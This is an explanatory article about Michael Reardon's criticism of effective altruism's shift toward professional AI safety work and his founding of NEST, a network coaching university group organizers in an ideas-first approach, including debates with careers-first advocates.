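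The public's opinion of effective altruism is harder to judge. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The poll measured fear of AI, so most respondents may still have no opinion of effective altruism.

### From candor to revival

Later in 2025, in *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, Reardon discussed people who had dropped effective altruism and described themselves only as working on AI safety. He accepted that neutral language helps organizations find allies, but worried that people who stop discussing their ultimate goals will gradually lose those goals, like a politician who starts compromising to win office and never stops.

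He illustrated this with a retreat held by a renamed effective altruism group. Only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, where he would once have expected around 70%, and attendees responded to a talk on earning to give with polite puzzlement. He said the story was fictionalized, so its numbers aren't evidence of a trend. A better example was 80,000 Hours, which had recently announced a new focus on AI. Reardon thought that comparing problems had been central to its work, and that his old employer was now telling people the comparison was finished. He had also met several people who had completed an introductory AI safety course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about human extinction.

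Some of his criticism applied to work like his own. He teased the movement for building "fancy think tanks staffed with Ivy Leaguers", and he doubted that the future depended on easing the regulatory burden on companies that adapt other firms' AI models. He was himself a Harvard graduate recruiting lawyers for LawAI, a think tank that works on AI law, though he did not mention it. He agreed that such organizations do valuable work, but he complained that their staff no longer spoke to student groups or attended the conferences where they would have to think about their basic reasons.

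A commenter described several ways this drift could happen. An organization might keep gathering influence until it was too late to use it, or hire outsiders who slowly changed its values. Its staff might also go on seeking status, as people do, in circles that no longer admired them for reducing extinction risk. Reardon thought all of these were happening and reinforcing one another, but did not know how much each contributed.

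In March 2026, Reardon's *Effective Altruism Will Be Great Again* gave a more complete history, arguing that FTX had accelerated two existing trends. The movement was becoming a profession, with good salaries and offices, and its members increasingly agreed that AI mattered more than anything else. In his account, building a professional AI safety field without the ideology had been a worthwhile experiment, but after the collapse it became "the only lifeboat in a storm". This explanation is more convincing than trauma alone, and it fits the cases of people who had avoided the label long before 2022.

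Anthropic's founders had committed to giving away most of their wealth, and Reardon predicted in the essay that the movement would be large, ambitious and proud of its name again within a few years. He mentioned the parallel with FTX and the risk of an AI bubble. A conflict of interest is another risk. As a user in burner2's thread had pointed out, people who expect money from Anthropic's founders may hesitate to criticize the company, and outsiders may discount what they say about AI.

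A Forum user who worked on something other than AI raised a more basic objection. The user doubted that a movement could value open inquiry above its conclusions while treating the importance of AI as settled, and said people in other fields now had less reason to attend its conferences because few people there could help with their work. Reardon conceded much of this. He wrote that 80,000 Hours and CEA had mostly lost interest in views that did not put AI first, which "does stack the deck" against other causes. But he thought people who disagreed could still cooperate, and he wanted groups where newcomers could compare problems and form their own views.

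That became the purpose of NEST. In *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop* (2026), the essay announcing it, Reardon allowed that some people might be right to keep quiet about their motives. But he wanted a serious counterweight, because he thought that people who never explain why they took up this work will have nobody to carry it on when they stop.

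## Founding a network to train university group organizers

In a note at the top of his March 2026 essay, Reardon wrote that he was starting a project to reinvigorate in-person effective altruism groups and wanted to hire a co-founder. Sarah Bluhm, who had a background in bioengineering and had worked on CEA's university groups team, became his co-founder at NEST. By late May she was offering help to student organizers from a NEST email address, and in June the two announced the organization on the Forum. As of November 2026, Reardon works at NEST.

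Reardon had been an organizer himself. In an earlier essay, *12 Theses on EA*, he wrote that he got involved in the movement in 2015 and had run both the law school's group and one for all of Harvard's graduate schools. He also mentioned ten months at a "safety-oriented AI org", evidently LawAI, which suggests that he left it in the second half of 2025.

### What NEST gives organizers

In the June announcement, *Building Ideas-First EA*, Reardon described the mission as teaching organizers "the craft of communicating EA ideas with courage and authenticity." He named 13 places where he and Bluhm most wanted to find people, including Harvard, Stanford, MIT, the University of Michigan and the University of Toronto. They planned to work intensively with seven of them. Reardon thought the groups at Chicago, Berkeley and Yale were thriving, but many others had only one to three committed members,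 who did not find their groups especially rewarding. Some universities had no group.

NEST offers organizers one-on-one coaching and multi-day workshops. Reardon wants them to know the ideas well enough to lead any discussion, so he and Bluhm drew up a list of about 200 concepts from economics, philosophy, game theory and statistics. A reader suggested several more, such as the demandingness objection (that a moral theory requires too much of people), and Reardon agreed that he should have included them. The founders also promised a library of about 200 essential articles, which they were still collecting and rating in August.

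Each of the seven groups can get a grant of up to $20,000 for expenses. Reardon wanted the groups to have good food and pleasant rooms, and did not want them to compete for students at a disadvantage "while Bain and McKinsey throw cocktail parties." He also offered to speak on campuses. One talk he had in mind would attack the "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics", a name for the habit of blaming people who help with a problem for not doing more, while people who ignore it escape blame.

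Staff are the most expensive part of the plan. Reardon thought it was easily worth paying at least one full-time person to build a group at each university, and said NEST might hire organizers to cover one or two campuses each. He expected finding suitable people to be harder than paying them, because the job requires good judgment, knowledge of the movement, hard work and an outgoing personality. It is unclear whether NEST has hired anyone yet.

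By August the plan was a little looser. In *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop*, Reardon wrote that NEST would partner with five to ten university groups and hold three workshops for a wider range of organizers. CEA was already working on a larger scale. One of its support programs worked with 189 organizers from 34 countries in 2024, who rated it highly. CEA was also starting to give extra attention to a few pilot universities that year, so NEST did not invent the idea of focusing on a few campuses. Reardon thought CEA's team would agree that they were spread too thin.

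A Forum user asked why the list left out Oxford, Cambridge and other leading universities abroad. Reardon said this was mostly because he and Bluhm were American, and Europe was too far away, physically and culturally, for such hands-on work.

NEST's funding is not public. alejoacelas (2026), in *Maybe do the thing you wish CEA would do*, counted NEST among the most exciting projects to come out of the movement in recent years. A reader who had been "beyond excited" by the launch asked who was paying for it, since they thought Open Philanthropy had lost interest in this kind of work. The reply listed other possible funders for community building but did not say who funded NEST. Reardon has referred to "my funders" without naming them. He has also written about using the small amount of support that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) still provides for open-ended discussion. He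 might have meant a grant to NEST, or just the conferences and groups that Coefficient Giving already funded through CEA.

### Why ideas first

An ideas-first group, as Reardon uses the term, helps its members work out which problems matter most, why, and what they should do about them, whereas a careers-first group tries to move its members into particular jobs or fields. He expects some members of ideas-first groups to go on to high-impact jobs, but NEST does not choose its activities to maximize their number.

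His first reason is that good ideas are scarcer than people to fill jobs. He thinks the world is complicated enough that nobody yet knows what most needs doing. In his view, steering students into existing roles does nothing to fix this, but helping clever people build their own picture of the world might. In the March essay, he criticized how few ideas AI safety has produced. He listed controls on computing power, alarming demonstrations of what AI can do, and AI companies' voluntary safety policies, and called them all "pretty weaksauce."

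If the existing plans are that weak, finding a better one is worth more than adding staff to the old ones. But an undergraduate discussion group is a very indirect way to find one, and people already working on the problem every day seem more likely to succeed. Reardon's evidence is mostly biographical. When he asks the people he most admires how they got into their work, they usually say they wanted to do good, read the philosopher Peter Singer and early 80,000 Hours articles, argued about abstract puzzles and built their own views. Those people joined when the movement had few jobs to offer, and he asked only the ones who succeeded. A careers-first movement might have produced just as many successful people.

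The second reason is that groups shape what their members go on to do. People put ideas into practice when someone tells them about a problem and when their friends admire them for working on it. Reardon compared this to sport in *12 Theses on EA*. He recalled that when he discovered the movement, most members saw themselves as supporters of good organizations and talked about where to donate, and few were competing for jobs. He thinks this built a deep pool of talent, because it is easier to get a fan to play for the team than to turn a job seeker into both a fan and a star. Fans are also less likely than job seekers to become disgruntled if they are never picked.

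His third reason concerns power. Reardon imagines someone who runs for the school board to improve schools, then realizes they could do more as mayor, and later as a member of Congress. They spend their career trading favors to win the next election, eventually lose one, and never get around to improving the schools. He contrasts this person with one who refuses to seek any power, even a college degree, and gives every spare dollar from a job at Starbucks to the local homeless. Everyone calls this second person wonderful, but nobody lends them any money to help. Reardon wants people to pursue power competently, but "only to the extent it serves goodness."

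This is an argument for ideas-first groups because people have to know what their influence is for before they can tell when to use it. A student who has only learned which jobs are influential has had little practice making that judgment. Reardon also wants members of the movement to hold each other to their aims. He does not explain how a student group could still do this 20 years later, when the temptation to keep accumulating power would be much greater.

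### How a campus group would work

Reardon estimates that any campus has at least 20 students who already know about effective altruism and sympathize with it. He thinks three to ten times as many, or 60 to 200, see themselves as "big questions" types and would enjoy the conversations. He tells organizers to consider it a wild success if 2% of their campus engages meaningfully with the group.

He gives no source for these figures, and they do not fit every campus on his list. The two groups total 80 to 220 students, which is 2% of a university with 4,000 to 11,000 students. The University of Michigan has more than 50,000 students, so 2% there would be over 1,000. The figures are more useful as a warning to organizers not to expect to win over everyone they meet.

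The organizer's first job is to be easy to find, with a website that shows faces, email addresses and the next event. The second is to hold events that anyone would feel comfortable approaching. In Reardon's favorite example, students at a table offer to donate to a charity of each visitor's choice. Visitors earn the money, perhaps by throwing darts or doing push-ups at 20 cents each, and then explain their choice. They record the donation on a form, where they can also ask for a one-on-one conversation and join the mailing list. He also suggests meetups for fans of popular science channels such as Kurzgesagt, and talks with titles like "Should Vegans Eat Beef?"

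People who want more then meet a member of the group's board, who mostly listens to what they think and suggests one or two ideas or readings that suit them. A reading might directly challenge what excites the newcomer most. This is close to what Reardon did as a career advisor, except that the conversation need not lead to a plan.

After that, the group centers on discussion. A member writes something or prepares a few remarks on a question that matters to the world, and the others make sure they understand it before they disagree. Leaders also run reading groups and retreats. Mjreard encouraged organizers to write their own syllabus and "facilitate the reading group you'd be excited to join", though he admitted this conflicts somewhat with launching a course quickly. Jobs come up when recommending one would be honest advice for a particular person.

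NEST's post *Pluralistic EA Stewardship* describes a similar group in gentler terms. NEST advises organizers to look for people who already respond to the ideas and spend less effort persuading those who don't. It judges a group by whether someone who cares most about global health feels as much at home as someone who cares most about AI governance. NEST also promises to give funding and approval liberally, which should suit energetic students but leaves a lot to the judgment of organizers who may be new to the work. It does tell them to discourage harmful behavior and remove people who cause trouble, and one commenter thought organizers easily underestimate the importance of this.

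### College EA Meetups Everywhere

In the summer of 2026, NEST sponsored a much larger trial of the first step. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, regularly advertises meetups for his readers around the world. This time he asked for volunteers to host effective altruism meetups at colleges. Astral Codex Ten's *College EA Meetups Everywhere* required hosts only to choose a date, time and place, and show up with a sign. NEST could reimburse food and other costs at the American colleges on its list, and give advice. Alexander guessed that between zero and 50 people would come to each meetup, and suggested that hosts at quieter schools bring a friend or a book.

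The final list had 79 meetups in 15 countries, 55 of them in the United States. Of the 13 places Reardon had named in June, only the Claremont Colleges were missing. Astral Codex Ten printed the organizers' notes, which showed that some were starting from very little. The host at Caltech wanted to "revive EA" there and asked for help with further events. Columbia's group was still waiting for the university to recognize it, the Johns Hopkins organizer had not yet been able to register a club, and Case Western Reserve was holding its first meeting. Other hosts, such as those at Berkeley and Stanford, already had groups and would probably have held an event anyway.

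The last meetup was scheduled for October 31. Attendance figures are not public, and it is not known how many meetups led to a regular group, which would be a much better measure of the campaign.

When Reardon announced the project in March, a Forum user asked whether effective altruism had depended on a social setting that no longer exists, in which case nobody could rebuild its old communities. Finding so many volunteers in a few weeks suggests that plenty of students are still interested, though it doesn't show that they will build anything like the groups Reardon remembers.

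### The case for careers first

In his call for hosts, Alexander made an argument that sounds more like careers-first organizing. He wrote that "the AGI clock is ticking" (AGI is AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He argued that the movement had plenty of new money from people who had grown rich through AI, but needed talented and motivated people to turn it into good outcomes. He still wanted the meetups to be fun, and asked existing groups to keep any recruitment pitch to five minutes.

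If he is right about how little time is left, ideas-first groups may be too slow. Most students who arrived in the fall of 2026 will graduate in 2030. A careers-first organizer could steer a promising first-year student into a summer research program within months, while an ideas-first group might spend those months discussing whether insects matter morally. If AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, filling a key safety job now could easily be worth more than a better-considered choice later. A careers-first organizer can value discussion and still think it can wait.

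The usual reply is that AI safety already has too many applicants. Reardon has mentioned openings with 300 applicants per place. In a post listed on the EA Forum's *Building effective altruism* page, a coach who had worked with more than 70 people trying to change careers called talk of a desperate talent shortage "deeply misleading."

Both sides could be right, since an employer can have hundreds of applicants and still not find the one it needs. Reardon takes roughly this view. He wrote that there are unlimited jobs, "but only for exceptional candidates", and that people who recruit for the field should say so early. A commenter replied that employers are very cautious and often cannot tell who is exceptional, so good people may go without a role indefinitely. Either way, sending more ordinary applicants to the same openings will not achieve much. Neither side has offered data on the more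 important question of which kind of group attracts and develops more exceptional people.

### 80,000 Hours' shift toward AI

80,000 Hours, Reardon's former employer, took the opposite approach in 2025, when it announced that it would focus on helping AGI go well. It acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off, and that some people would prefer its old strategy of covering many problems. Reardon was one of them, and in *12 Theses on EA* he wrote that he would rather it research a reasonably varied set of promising jobs and problems, explain how its own staff resolved the hardest disagreements, and leave the decision to readers, who might be just as capable of making it.

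In response to his earlier complaint that the charity was treating the comparison as finished, Koehler wrote that people and organizations have always needed to choose some intermediate goal to aim at in order to do good. The menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, last updated in September 2026, still lists factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems. But it lists AI first, and a student who wants help comparing these problems will find much less new work on the non-AI problems than in the past.

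In a more recent Forum comment, Reardon was more generous. He agreed that effective altruism had lost something, but thought 80,000 Hours had a strong argument that the world had gained enough to make up for it. As he described their reasoning, the people the charity now sends into AI safety and related fields will do more good than the people it puts off would have done. He had talked to the staff and knew they had made this trade-off deliberately. More broadly, he argued that by effective altruism's own standards, it is sometimes best to stop comparing problems and act.

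This is a large concession from someone whose organization exists to help people compare problems. He made a similar one in the discussion of his March essay, saying that dwelling on these questions may not be very useful given how urgent AI is. When a user asked how his project differed from CEA's, he said that CEA feels it has to count particular jobs and actions as successes. Of his own approach, he said, "I'm not maximizing impact. I'm maximizing EA ideas." He expected good results to follow, but would let people do what they liked with the ideas.

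That defense of NEST states what he wants more than it argues for it. His better argument is that community building is neglected. With so much of the movement's money and attention going to AI, a small organization can add more by doing what the others have stopped doing. He admitted that he is biased, because this is the work that excites him. He also thinks people who choose AI need to compare it with other problems, since without understanding those it is hard to see why AI is so important or what it would mean for everyone's welfare. These points make a good case for having a few groups like NEST's, but they do not show that most groups should work this way. Reardon has said that projects that directly tackle big problems complement his own.

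### How to tell whether it works

Coefficient Giving, a funder that favors careers-first programs, judged career advising and fellowship programs in several countries by how many high-impact career changes they could bring about for the money. Reardon thinks that counting how many participants end up at particular organizations is too prescriptive, because it discourages people from forming their own views. He also thinks some community builders spend up to 20% of their best hours on measurement and planning when they could be trying things that excite them.

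Reardon's own measure of success is whether, when he visits a group, he is impressed by the arguments people make against him or learns something important about a big problem. He would also consider NEST a failure if very few people went on to ambitious, impactful work, though he would interpret that broadly. Outsiders could not check the first measure, and Reardon is not an impartial judge of the people he coaches. The second measure is closer to what Coefficient Giving counts than his rhetoric suggests, and NEST could report on it without telling anyone which job to take.

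One user raised a more practical objection. The user had trouble seeing how one group could serve everyone when half the potential audience thinks AI is clearly the biggest thing happening and the other half thinks it is clearly overhyped. Reardon replied that effective altruism is mainly a question and a set of tools for understanding what the world needs, and that people should come to it to form a worldview. The user agreed that an organizer could easily hold one session on why people disagree about AI, but thought that any more concrete topic after that risked losing half the audience.
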